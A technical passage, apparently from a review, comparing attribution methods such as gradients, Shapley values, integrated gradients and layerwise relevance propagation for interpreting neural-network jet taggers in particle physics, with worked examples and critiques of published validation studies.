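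*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) went further, with a generator that builds graphs to specification and aims to exclude redundant patterns, trivial solutions and weak predictors. When several explanations are valid, the paper's accuracy score uses the closest match. Of eight explainers, SubgraphX was the most accurate on average, but none did well on every measure. For explanations based on the points' features, the most faithful method beat random scores by only 0.001. Other methods have since come first on other benchmarks, and Chaszczewicz reports that the ranking changes with the dataset and the network's architecture. Careful construction makes it more plausible that a good network used the planted pattern, but it doesn't show how much of the pattern the network needed.

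### Ways to find out what a network uses

The most direct remedy is to build data in which the classes differ in only one quantity. If everything else has the same joint distribution in both classes, any network that beats chance on new examples, whatever its architecture, must use that quantity.

The condition is hard to meet with jets. In the artificial jets of Kasieczka and colleagues, quarks and gluons differ only in the colour factor, but that difference shifts the distribution of every $\mathcal{T}_N$. Even if someone isolated a single property, such as the distance between two prongs, every observable that varies with it would remain a candidate. The proof would also hold only for the network trained on those jets, because a tagger trained on ordinary jets can use other information.

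Data planing starts from ordinary jets and removes a difference by reweighting. *DisCo Fever* (2020) gives the recipe. Sort the training jets of each class into bins of the chosen observable, and give jet $i$ of class $C$ the weight

$$w_i=\frac{A_C}{n_{C}(b_i)},$$

where $n_C(b_i)$ is the number of jets of that class in its bin and $A_C$ sets the class's overall weight. If a mass bin holds 900 QCD jets and 300 signal jets, weights proportional to 1/900 and 1/300 make the two groups count equally. With every bin balanced, mass alone says nothing about the class. One then trains a new network on the weighted jets, tests it without weights, and takes the loss of performance as a measure of what the observable contributed.

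*Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers* (2019) applied planing to jet mass, and the AUC fell by nearly 11%, to 0.778. But flattening the mass also flattened the difference in $\tau_1$, which correlates with it, so the drop measures the combined effect of mass and its correlates. The drop can also miss part of mass's effect, because planing balances mass alone and not its combinations with other observables. For example, $C_2$ changes with the overall width of a jet, so a network might still use mass to judge whether a given $C_2$ is high or low. The comparison also involves two networks, so a drop shows that the information was available and that training could exploit it, but the original network may have classified jets in another way.

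Reweighting can also be used to test the original network. *Jet-Images* (2015) evaluated trained networks on jets reweighted to remove the differences between classes in transverse momentum, mass and $\tau_{21}$, and also trained a new network with those weights. If the original network still separates the classes, it has learned something beyond these three quantities, but the test doesn't show whether it also uses them.

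The remaining option is to fix the computation by hand. If a perceptron's weights are zero for $\mathcal{T}_1$ and $\mathcal{T}_2$ and nonzero for $\mathcal{T}_3$, its output depends on $\mathcal{T}_3$ but not on $\mathcal{T}_1$ or $\mathcal{T}_2$, whatever the data look like. An attribution method that credits $\mathcal{T}_1$ with affecting this output is wrong. Hand-built networks serve the same purpose for images. But these networks are simple, so a method may pass on one and still fail on a trained tagger that spreads a calculation over a million parameters.

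Even when we know exactly what a network computes, an attribution method that scores each input needs its own rule for dividing the output among them. Suppose a network is built to output exactly $\tau_2/\tau_1$. It uses both inputs, but the formula doesn't determine how much of Jet A's output of 0.08 to attribute to each.

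## How do attribution methods divide a network's score among its inputs?

Attribution methods split an output, such as Jet A's $\tau_2/\tau_1$ of 0.08, differently because they measure different things. Here $f(x)$ is the output and $a_i$ is the score a method gives to input $i$. Some methods measure how fast $f$ changes when $x_i$ changes slightly. Others compare the output for the jet with the output when $x_i$ is missing. Few networks can run with an input missing, so these methods replace its value instead, often with its value in a chosen reference input $x'$, called the baseline.

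*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods by how they remove an input, which output they measure, and how they turn the results into one score per input. There is no obvious way to remove an input from a jet, because the jet's energy shares must add up to one.

### Gradients

The simplest score is the partial derivative,

$$a_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

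The gradient with respect to $x_i$ measures how much the network's output would change per unit change in $x_i$ near this jet. It needs no baseline, and one backward pass computes it for all inputs.

A slope is not a contribution, however. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments that grow to a capital of $C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if someone has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, then 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars came from the first. Multiplying each slope by its input gives this second answer:

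$$a_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient times input multiplies each input $x_i$ by the derivative of the score with respect to $x_i$. For a linear function, this product equals the drop in output when $x_i$ is set to zero, so the method's implicit baseline is zero. For a curved function, the product only estimates that drop by extrapolating the local slope to $x_i = 0$.

Both scores fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although it is the only input. A similar problem arises when a tagger is almost certain of a top jet, because its output probability is close to 1 and barely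 changes with the inputs.

### Occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion replaces one input with its baseline value and records the drop in the output:

$$a_i=f(x)-f(x\text{ with }x_i\to x_i').$$

This is how much the output drops when input $i$ alone is removed. Two redundant inputs therefore both get zero, as in the graph benchmarks.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of sharing costs among players, avoid this by removing inputs in every possible combination. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present. With $n$ inputs,

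$$a_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The formula is equivalent to a procedure that starts with no inputs, adds them one at a time in a random order, and records how much the output changes when input $i$ is added. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of this change over all orders. In each order, the changes from all the inputs add up to the difference between the network's output for the full jet and its output for the empty one, so the Shapley values do too. The exact sum takes a long time to compute. For one particle in a jet of 50, it has $2^{49}$ terms, about 560 trillion, so practical versions sample them.

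The formula leaves $v(S)$ open. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare several choices, including

$$v(S)=f(x_S;\,x'_{\text{rest}})\qquad\text{and}\qquad v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\big].$$

The formula on the left replaces the inputs outside $S$ with baseline values. A variant averages over many baselines drawn from the data. The formula on the right, the conditional version, averages over jets that match the one being explained on the inputs in $S$. The Shapley value is provably the only rule with certain desirable properties, but only once $v$ is fixed. Covert and colleagues favour the conditional version as the only one consistent with the axioms of probability. Sundararajan and Najmi object that it can credit an input the model never uses if that input is correlated with one it does use. The conditional version is also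 harder to compute, since the conditional distribution is usually unknown and, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes, has to be approximated.

Patel and Ganguly use a Shapley method for graph networks called GNNShap, in which the players are the links between points. It computes $v(S)$ as the probability of the predicted class after switching off every link outside $S$. They score each point by averaging the Shapley values of its links.

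### Integrated gradients

Instead of adding inputs one by one, integrated gradients turns them all up together. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the jet, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each input has travelled:

$$a_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt.$$

The integrated-gradients scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In their example of a function that flattens out, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second. The average gradient of one half, multiplied by the input change of 2, gives $x$ the full credit of 1. The method takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, far fewer than Shapley values need. It also requires fewer strange inputs. The halfway point between a picture and a black image is a dimmer copy of the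 picture, while Shapley values require mixtures of black and original pixels.

Paths other than the straight line also satisfy completeness. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) uses curved paths, whose scores have the same total but are divided differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others have since found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness, and they offer sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. Sundararajan and Najmi derive Shapley values with a baseline from a slightly different set, so choosing between the axioms is unlikely to be easier than choosing between the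 methods.

### Layerwise relevance propagation

Layerwise relevance propagation (LRP) follows the network's own calculation backwards. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to $f(x)$. Each neuron then hands its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, until all of it reaches the inputs. Ideally nothing is lost on the way, so that every layer has the same total:

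$$f(x)=\sum_k R_k^{(l+1)}=\sum_j R_j^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_i R_i^{(1)}.$$

Bach and colleagues point out that many divisions satisfy this condition, some of them meaningless, so a method needs a separate rule for dividing the score.

Neuron $k$ adds up contributions $x_jw_{jk}$ from the layer below, where $x_j$ is a neuron's activation and $w_{jk}$ a weight, plus a constant $b_k$, the bias. The epsilon rule divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

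$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{x_jw_{jk}}{\sum_i x_iw_{ik}+b_k\pm\epsilon}\,R_k.$$

The small number $\epsilon$, which takes the sign of the sum before it, stops the fraction from blowing up when that sum is close to zero. The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_j=\sum_k\left(\alpha\,\frac{(x_jw_{jk})^+}{\sum_i(x_iw_{ik})^+}-\beta\,\frac{(x_jw_{jk})^-}{\sum_i(x_iw_{ik})^-}\right)R_k,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1.$$

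Bach and colleagues write the same rule with a plus sign and $\alpha+\beta=1$, so their $\beta$ has the opposite sign. Common settings are $\alpha=2,\beta=1$, which produces sharp heatmaps, and $\alpha=1,\beta=0$, which ignores negative contributions (*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, 2016).

An example with one neuron shows how much the rule matters. Suppose the neuron receives contributions of 3 and −1 from two inputs and has a bias of 2, so its output and its relevance are both 4.

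| Rule | First input (+3) | Second input (−1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, $\epsilon=0$ | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Epsilon, $\epsilon=1$ | 2.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Alpha-beta (2, 1), bias left out | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta (2, 1), bias counted as a positive contribution | 4.8 | −4 | 0.8 |
| Alpha-beta (1, 0), bias left out | 4 | 0 | 4 |

With $\epsilon=0$ the inputs receive only 2 of the 4 units of relevance. The bias supplied half of the neuron's output, so the other 2 units are assigned to it and are not passed down to the inputs. In general the bias receives a fraction $b_k/(\sum_i x_iw_{ik}+b_k)$ of the relevance, and a larger $\epsilon$ absorbs more. Leaving the bias out of the denominators restores the total, but it attributes the bias's contribution to the inputs.

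Agarwal, Hay and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable AI for ML jet taggers using expert variables*, apply the epsilon rule to the fully connected layers of their convolutional taggers and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers. Relevance is then no longer conserved, which they do not consider a major drawback. It may not be one for ranking inputs within a single jet, but the share of relevance lost can vary between jets, which makes their scores harder to compare.

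LRP has no explicit baseline, but under the rules above an input whose value is zero gets zero relevance, so zero acts as a baseline. Ancona and colleagues proved that the epsilon rule gives the same scores as gradient times input in the common case where all the network's nonlinear steps are ReLUs and $\epsilon$ is negligible.

### GradCAM and GNNExplainer

GradCAM looks at a layer inside the network instead of at its inputs. In the version for graphs that Patel and Ganguly use, $H_{ik}$ is the activation of point $i$ in channel $k$, where a channel is one of the numbers the layer computes for every point. GradCAM averages the slope of the class score $y$ over all $N$ points to get one weight per channel, and then adds up each point's weighted activations:

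$$\alpha_k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{\partial y}{\partial H_{ik}},\qquad a_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kH_{ik}\Big).$$

A high score means that point $i$ has large values in channels that raise the class score. The final ReLU discards evidence against the class. The method doesn't remove inputs or use a baseline, but it does require a choice of layer. Patel and Ganguly take the highest score a point reaches in any layer. After several layers, a point's activations also contain information from its neighbours, so a high score at one particle may reflect information from another.

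GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the graph that is enough to reproduce the prediction. It gives each link $e$ an adjustable number $M_e$, converts it to a strength $m_e$ between 0 and 1, and multiplies the messages along that link by $m_e$. It does the same for the input features with strengths $s$. Then it minimises

$$-\log P(\hat y\mid m,s)+\lambda_1\sum_e m_e+\lambda_2\sum_e\big[-m_e\log m_e-(1-m_e)\log(1-m_e)\big],$$

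where $\hat y$ is the network's original prediction. The first term keeps the prediction, the $\lambda_1$ term makes links costly, and the $\lambda_2$ term pushes strengths towards 0 or 1. Nothing in this objective divides up the output. The strengths describe one sufficient set of links, and how small that set is depends on $\lambda_1$.

| Method | Question it answers | Baseline or removal rule |
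|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | How fast does the output change near this jet? | None |
| Gradient times input | What would the output lose if its local slope held all the way to zero? | Zero, implicitly |
| Occlusion | What does the output lose if only this input goes? | A replacement value, often zero |
| Shapley values | What does this input add, averaged over all orders of adding inputs? | A baseline or an average over data |
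| Integrated gradients | How much of the change from baseline to jet builds up through this input? | A baseline and a path |
| LRP | How much of the output traces back to this input through the weighted sums? | None stated; an input of zero gets zero |
| GradCAM | Which points have high values in channels that raise the class score? | None, but a choice of layer |
| GNNExplainer | Which few links are enough for the prediction? | Weakening links towards zero |

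### A network that computes the two-point correlation

Now take a "network" that outputs exactly the two-point function $e_2$,

$$f(z)=\sum_{i<j}z_iz_j\theta_{ij},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ stands for the distance $\Delta R_{ij}$. Jet A's shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 sit at positions 0, 0.4 and 0.1, and its pair terms of 0.072, 0.006 and 0.009 give an output of 0.087. Let the energy shares be the inputs and keep the directions fixed. Removing a particle means setting its share to zero without changing the others.

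The slope for particle $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}=\sum_{j\neq i}z_j\theta_{ij},$$

which gives

$$0.3\times0.4+0.1\times0.1=0.13,$$
$$0.6\times0.4+0.1\times0.3=0.27,$$
$$0.6\times0.1+0.3\times0.3=0.15$$

for the particles with shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The softest particle ranks above the hardest. This looks like a mistake, but it correctly answers the question that the gradient poses. A particle's own share does not appear in its slope, which measures how much *other* energy lies how far away. The softest particle has 0.9 of the jet's energy around it, and a third of that is at a distance of 0.3. The hardest has only 0.4 around it. A little extra energy would therefore raise the output more at position 0.1 than at position 0.

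Multiplying each gradient by the particle's share gives 0.078, 0.081 and 0.015, and the softest particle drops to last place. Occlusion gives the same numbers because $f$ is linear in each share when the others are held fixed. The numbers add up to 0.174, exactly twice the output, because each term in $f$ depends on a pair of particles. Removing either particle makes the whole term zero, so occlusion counts the term once for each particle.

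Shapley values split each pair's term equally between its two particles. If particles are added one at a time, the term appears when the later of the two is added, and each is the later one in half of all orders. The particles therefore get 0.039, 0.0405 and 0.0075, which add up to 0.087. Integrated gradients from zero gives the same values. At a fraction $t$ of the way from the empty jet to the full one, every slope is $t$ times its final value, so its average along the path is half its final value.

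In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) derive how attribution methods divide a network's output in general. They decompose the output into effects of single inputs and interactions among groups of inputs, where an interaction vanishes if any member of its group is missing. Occlusion gives each member the whole interaction, and Shapley values give each an equal part. Integrated gradients divides each product in proportion to the powers in it. For a term such as $z_1^2z_2$, which occurs in some energy flow polynomials, particle 1 gets two thirds from integrated gradients and one half from Shapley values. The two methods agree on $e_2$ only because every share appears there to the first power.

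Integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree on one of the Particle Transformer's pair quantities, $\min(p_{T,i},p_{T,j})$ times the distance. In Jet A, the softer core has 0.3 of the energy and the two cores are 0.4 apart, so this quantity is $0.3\times0.4=0.12$. The softer core has the smaller share all along the straight path from zero, so integrated gradients gives it the full 0.12 and gives the harder core nothing. Shapley values give 0.06 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same disagreement for the minimum of two numbers and call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective".

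No list of one score per particle can predict how much $e_2$ falls for every set of particles removed. Removing both cores lowers it by 0.087, but their Shapley values add up to 0.0795 and their occlusion scores to 0.159. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, occlusion, integrated gradients and the LRP epsilon rule predict every such drop only when the network behaves linearly. They also deleted pixels from handwritten digits in order of importance. The order from occlusion changed the output faster at first because occlusion had identified the pixels that matter individually. After about 20 pixels, the order from integrated gradients did better because it had identified pixels that matter together.

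LRP requires $f$ to be a network. Suppose a ReLU network closely matches both $e_2$ and its gradients. The epsilon rule then gives the same scores as gradient times input, which total 0.174, and the biases receive the remaining −0.087. Removing the biases would not solve this, because doubling all inputs would then double the network's output but quadruple $e_2$.

GradCAM depends even more on how the network is built. If the last layer stores half of each pair's term at each of its two particles and the output is the sum over particles, the scores are 0.039, 0.0405 and 0.0075. If it stores each term at the harder particle instead, the scores are 0.078, 0.009 and 0, even though both networks give the same output for every jet. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a method defective if it gives different scores to two networks that compute the same function, and they criticise LRP for this.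 Their objection is strong if the aim is to explain the function, but weaker if the aim is to find where a particular network stores the information.

GNNExplainer needs a decision to explain, so suppose the network calls a jet two-pronged when $e_2$ exceeds 0.05. The link between the two hard cores contributes 0.072, which is enough on its own, so with a large enough penalty on links the mask keeps only that link. The softest particle then gets no credit, although its two links contribute 0.015 of the total 0.087. If the links are the players, Shapley values return the three terms 0.072, 0.006 and 0.009 exactly, because the output is a sum over links. Dividing the score is therefore difficult here only when each particle must have its own number.

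### Rescaling and other baselines

Setting the largest share of Jet A to zero leaves shares that add up to 0.4. A real jet's shares add up to 1, so a network trained on energy shares has never seen an input like this. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the output may change only because the input is unfamiliar. A physicist might prefer to delete the particle and recompute the remaining particles' shares.

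Without the hardest particle, the other two have shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and are still 0.3 apart. The output is 0.056, so the drop is 0.031 instead of 0.078. Without the softest particle, the two cores have shares of two thirds and one third, and the output rises slightly to 0.089. The softest particle therefore gets a negative score. It lies between the cores and holds energy that would otherwise be counted at their full separation of 0.4.

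| Method | Share 0.6 | Share 0.3 | Share 0.1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Gradient times input | 0.078 | 0.081 | 0.015 | 0.174 |
| Occlusion | 0.078 | 0.081 | 0.015 | 0.174 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 0.039 | 0.0405 | 0.0075 | 0.087 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.039 | 0.0405 | 0.0075 | 0.087 |
| Occlusion, rescaled | 0.031 | 0.075 | −0.002 | 0.104 |
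| Shapley values, rescaled | 0.027 | 0.049 | 0.011 | 0.087 |
| Gradient times input, rescaled | −0.026 | 0.029 | −0.002 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from equal shares | 0.040 | −0.008 | −0.033 | −0.002 |

After rescaling, occlusion and gradient times input no longer agree. The gradient-times-input scores now sum to zero, because multiplying all momenta by the same factor no longer changes the output. Integrated gradients from zero fails because the integral for each particle diverges. The rescaled output is 0.087 everywhere on the path except at the empty jet, where it is undefined.

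If the network's inputs are all jets with these three directions, two of the shares determine the third. Conditional removal of any single particle averages over jets that agree on the other two shares, so it returns the original jet and leaves the score unchanged.

The last row of the table uses a baseline jet in which each of the three particles has a share of one third. Its output is 0.089, almost the same as Jet A's, so there is hardly any difference to explain. According to the scores, moving energy to the hardest particle raises the output by 0.040 and taking it from the other two lowers it by 0.041, so the two changes nearly cancel.

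A baseline of zero also means different things for different inputs. In a jet image, a pixel of zero contains no energy, so zero reasonably represents absence. For an expert variable such as $\tau_{21}$, zero is the strongest possible sign of two prongs. Shifting the variable so that its average is zero, as is common before training, makes the baseline an average jet. If the input is a logarithm, $\ln z=0$ represents a particle with all the jet's energy. Even the plain gradient depends on how the input is expressed. With $\ln z_i$ as the input, it is $z_i\,\partial f/\partial z_i$, so the values become 0.078, 0.081 and 0.015, and the softest particle no longer outranks the hardest.

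Gradient times input has a similar problem with directions. Suppose the inputs are the particles' positions and the energy shares stay fixed. With the origin at the hardest particle, the method gives the three particles 0, 0.084 and 0.003. With the origin at the jet's energy-weighted centre, it gives them 0.031, 0.057 and −0.001. Both sets add up to 0.087, and $e_2$ does not depend on the origin. So a preprocessing step that centres the jet can move about a third of the credit onto the hardest particle.

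Attribution methods give different answers for Jet A's ratio $\tau_2/\tau_1$. Gradient times input assigns 0.077 to $\tau_2$ and −0.077 to $\tau_1$, since the ratio rises with $\tau_2$ and falls with $\tau_1$. Shapley values with Jet B as the baseline assign −0.122 to $\tau_2$ and −0.135 to $\tau_1$, which together account for the gap between Jet A's ratio and Jet B's much higher 0.333. Jet A has a smaller $\tau_2$ and a larger $\tau_1$, and the two differences contribute about equally to the gap.

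All of these numbers are correct, but knowing the function exactly was not enough to choose between them, because we had not specified what the attribution should measure. Testing an attribution against a known function therefore requires stating the inputs, the baseline or removal rule, and how to divide interactions, then computing the correct answer for those choices. Testing integrated gradients against occlusion scores would count a difference in definition as an error.

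Testing with an input that the observable does not depend on avoids most of the disagreement between these methods. Electric charge, for example, does not appear in $e_2$. If the network also received each particle's charge, the gradient, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values from a fixed baseline would all have to be exactly zero for that input. Only conditional Shapley values could be nonzero, if charge were correlated with energy.

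## Does relevance propagation pick out the variables that carry the information?

The formula for $e_2$ shows which inputs have no effect, but a trained network has no such formula. In 2020, Agarwal and colleagues addressed this by putting uninformative inputs into the data. They generated artificial jets in which some quantities have the same distribution in both classes, trained taggers on them, and recorded where layerwise relevance propagation (LRP) assigned relevance. Their toy networks have between 43,000 and 270,000 parameters, far fewer than a Particle Transformer. The study is still closer to a controlled test than studies of ordinary simulated jets, because the recipe for the data fixes exactly how the two classes differ.

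### Toy jets with two uninformative inputs

Each toy jet consists of two subjets with ten particles each. An angle $\theta$ separates the subjets, which carry shares $z$ and $1-z$ of the momentum, and the radii $r_1$ and $r_2$ limit how far each subjet's particles spread. The one million jets are split equally between signal and background. In the signal, $z$ and $\theta$ follow bell curves centred on 0.2 and 0.5. In the background, they follow exponential distributions with means of 0.03 and 0.01. The radii have the same uniform distribution in both classes, so they contain no information about the class and serve as negative controls, which a sound attribution method should score near zero.

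Agarwal and colleagues turned each jet into an image of 16 by 16 pixels and trained a convolutional network, which reached an AUC close to 1 from the images alone. They then added $z$, $\theta$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ as expert variables. These skip the convolutional layers and enter just before the last few layers, which combine them with the features extracted from the image. They trained this network four times.

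To get one score per variable, they divided all the relevances in a jet by the largest absolute value among them, added up the absolute values of the pixels' relevances into one score for the image, and averaged over all jets. In all four trainings, $z$ and $\theta$ scored far higher than the other inputs. The radii scored low, and the image scored between 0 and 0.1. In most jets, $z$ ranked first and the image last.

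Only the result for the radii can count as right or wrong. Given the toy model's parameters, $z$ alone would order about 998 of 1,000 signal–background pairs correctly, and $\theta$ alone would fail on fewer than one pair in a million. A network could therefore rely on either one, and no theory determines how much it should use each. The image also contains $z$, as the brightness of a subjet, so a high score for the image would not have been a mistake either. Agarwal and colleagues expected the network to ignore the image because the four expert variables describe the toy jets completely. That is plausible, since the expert variables offer a shorter route to the output, but nothing in the data requires the network to use that route.

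The radii are a fair but easy test, because ranking the variables by how well each separates the classes, without using the network, would also put the radii at the bottom. An input without information can still affect a network, as the small leftover weights in the perceptrons of Kasieczka and colleagues showed. Changing $r_1$ alone would test directly whether the output depends on it.

### The recurrent network's different answer

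The same toy jets can also be written as lists of 20 particles, with each particle's momentum share and position relative to the subjet's axis. For a convolutional network that takes these lists as input, most of the relevance fell on $z$ and $\theta$, as it did for the image network. A recurrent network, which processes the list two particles at a time and retains information from earlier ones, was about as accurate, but most of its relevance fell on the list, mainly on the particles' momentum shares.

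The shares of one subjet's particles add up to $z$ and those of the other to $1-z$. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that both kinds of network use the same information, which the recurrent network takes from the particles and the convolutional ones take from the ready-made variable. Their data are consistent with this conclusion but do not establish it, partly because the LRP rules also differed, with the recurrent network using the epsilon rule throughout. A direct test would feed the recurrent network the particle list of a signal jet together with the $z$ and $\theta$ of a background jet, and check whether the output follows the particle list or the two variables.

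Summing absolute relevances also favours the list, because a group's score can grow with the number of inputs it contains. Suppose an image has 20 bright pixels, ten with a relevance of +0.02 and ten with −0.02. Their contributions to the output cancel, but their absolute values add up to 0.4, which would place the image above an expert variable with a relevance of 0.3. This bias strengthens the result for the toy images, because the image scored at most 0.1 despite it, but weakens the result for the recurrent network, where the list supplies 60 numbers and each expert variable only one. Adding the signed relevances within each jet before taking the absolute value would remove the bias, although real contributions of opposite sign would then cancel too.

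### Z jets and the top-five check

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis on more realistic jets from the simulation program Pythia. The signal was Z bosons decaying to a bottom quark and its antiquark, and the background was QCD jets. They kept 552,000 jets with a $p_T$ above 200 GeV and a groomed mass (the mass after removing soft, wide-angle radiation) between 50 and 150 GeV. The expert variables included N-subjettiness, the jet's mass before and after grooming, the distance between the subjets, and their momentum share. They also included the number of particles of each kind in the jet and how far from the collision its most displaced particle was produced, which carry information about flavour, the type of quark behind the jet. The simulation did not include a detector, so the AUCs are higher than an experiment could expect.

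| Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Image | 0.932 |
| Expert variables without flavour | 0.957 |
| Expert variables with flavour | 0.976 |
| Image and all expert variables | 0.984 |
| Particle list and the five most relevant expert variables | 0.994 |
| Particle list and all expert variables | 0.995 |
| Particle list in a recurrent network, with or without expert variables | 0.975 |

Preprocessing explains part of the image's low AUC. It rescales every image so that the two subjets are the same distance apart, and it divides the brightness by the jet's total momentum. Without the distance and the momentum, a network cannot calculate the jet's mass. The image also omits where particles were produced. Mass and displacement were among the variables with the most relevance, as they should be if LRP finds what the expert variables add to the image.

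Unlike in the toy model, the image scored higher than any single expert variable. Part of its higher score may come from summing over pixels. Summing may also raise the score of the particle list, which adds up 340 absolute values (17 quantities for each of 20 particles).

The main quantitative support for the ranking comes from a retraining test. Agarwal and colleagues trained a new network on the particle list and the five expert variables with the highest relevance. It scored 0.994, almost matching the 0.995 of the network with all the expert variables. They conclude that the top variables contain the main factors in the network's decision. Rai and Ganguly later cited the study as confirming that the importance of substructure observables to taggers is in line with theory.

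The check shows that five expert variables are enough when the network also has the particle list, but not that LRP chose them well, because five others might have worked equally well. The list already contains each particle's momentum, direction, type, charge and displacement, and most of the expert variables can be calculated from these. The recurrent network's AUC was 0.975 with or without its two expert variables, $\tau_{21}$ and the number of charged hadrons, so any two variables that did no harm would have passed a top-two check there. The check still lacks a comparison with networks trained with five randomly chosen expert variables, and perhaps with one trained with the five that scored lowest.

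Such checks can have trouble separating a good ranking from other choices of observables, as a later study of top jets shows. *Boosted top tagging and its interpretation using Shapley values* (2022) trained decision trees on 49 observables and reached an AUC of 0.967. The 15 observables with the highest Shapley values gave 0.966, but the jet mass and 15 N-subjettiness ratios, chosen without any attribution, gave 0.964. Nine simple correlation functions plus the mass gave 0.960, although none of the nine had made the top 15. A good ranking could therefore improve on the AUC of these alternatives by only a few thousandths.

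Das, Kasieczka and Shih (2022), in *Feature Selection with Distance Correlation*, did compare their selected variables with random ones. They chose energy flow polynomials for top tagging one at a time from a pool of 7,320, using a statistical measure of how much each would add to those already chosen. They also made ten random selections of each size. Random polynomials improved the tagger too, but less than the chosen ones did.

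With nine selected polynomials and three basic jet variables, the tagger reached a background rejection of about 1,250 at a threshold that keeps 30% of top jets. A network given all the polynomials reached 844. The AUCs were nearly the same, at 0.982 and 0.980. The selection did not use LRP, so this result is not evidence that relevance scores identify informative variables. It does show that comparison with random choices can distinguish a good selection from a mediocre one, particularly at a strict threshold.

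In other fields, methods for selecting variables have not always beaten random choice. In *Random feature baselines provide distributional performance and feature selection benchmarks*, Ellis, Airaud and Patel (2024) predicted diseases from blood proteins and found that randomly chosen proteins did about as well as the same number selected in published work. *Worse than Random* (2026) reports that no method for selecting variables without labels beat random selection consistently and significantly.

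Newer benchmarks routinely include such controls. *SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) compares selection methods with random choice on 71 datasets. It also adds columns of pure noise and counts how many each method selects. These columns serve the same purpose in real data as $r_1$ and $r_2$, and anyone could add them to a jet tagger's expert variables.

Rai and Ganguly used a random comparison for parts of a network instead of inputs. They selected six of the 16 attention heads in their small Particle Transformer, the units that control how much each particle draws on the others. These six alone recovered 97.3% of the full AUC, but that result is less decisive than it sounds because about 4% of randomly chosen sets of six did at least as well.

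### Three top taggers and three measures of importance

Khot, Neubauer and Roy (2023), in *A Detailed Study of Interpretability of Deep Neural Network based Top Taggers*, first released in 2022, compared LRP with other measures on the Top Quark Tagging reference dataset. They used three fairly simple networks:

- TopoDNN, a fully connected network that takes the momentum and direction of the 30 most energetic particles
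- MB8S, a fully connected network that takes 20 N-subjettiness variables, the jet's mass and its $p_T$
- the Particle Flow Network, the unrestricted counterpart of the Energy Flow Network

The inputs to TopoDNN and MB8S were ranked separately by ΔAUC (the drop in AUC when an input is replaced by its average or by zero in every jet), sampled Shapley values, and LRP.

ΔAUC and Shapley values mostly agreed on which inputs mattered, though not on their order. In MB8S, for example, the jet mass ranked lower by ΔAUC than by Shapley values. For TopoDNN, both methods ranked the directions of the second and third most energetic particles highly. Preprocessing puts the most energetic particle at the origin, so these directions show how far apart the jet's hardest particles are, which is sensible information to use when looking for three prongs.

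LRP ranked the inputs differently. In TopoDNN it put several particle momenta first, including some that hardly separate top jets from QCD jets. In MB8S it assigned the jet's $p_T$ a large relevance for QCD jets. This $p_T$ is close to a negative control, because all jets in the dataset have $p_T$ between 550 and 650 GeV, the two classes have very similar distributions, and $p_T$ has almost no correlation with the other inputs. It is a less clean control than the toy radii, because the angle between a top quark's decay products depends on $p_T$, so $p_T$ could help in combination with other inputs. But when Khot and colleagues trained MB8S without it, the AUC stayed at 0.980.

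Their explanation is that LRP also counts what an input contributes when it takes its average value. Write $\bar x_k$ for the average of input $k$ and $r_k$ for its relevance. If the inputs are only weakly correlated, then approximately

$$r_k(x)\approx r_k(\bar x_k)+\delta_k,\qquad \delta_k=f(x)-f(x\text{ with }x_k\to\bar x_k)\approx\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\,(x_k-\bar x_k).$$

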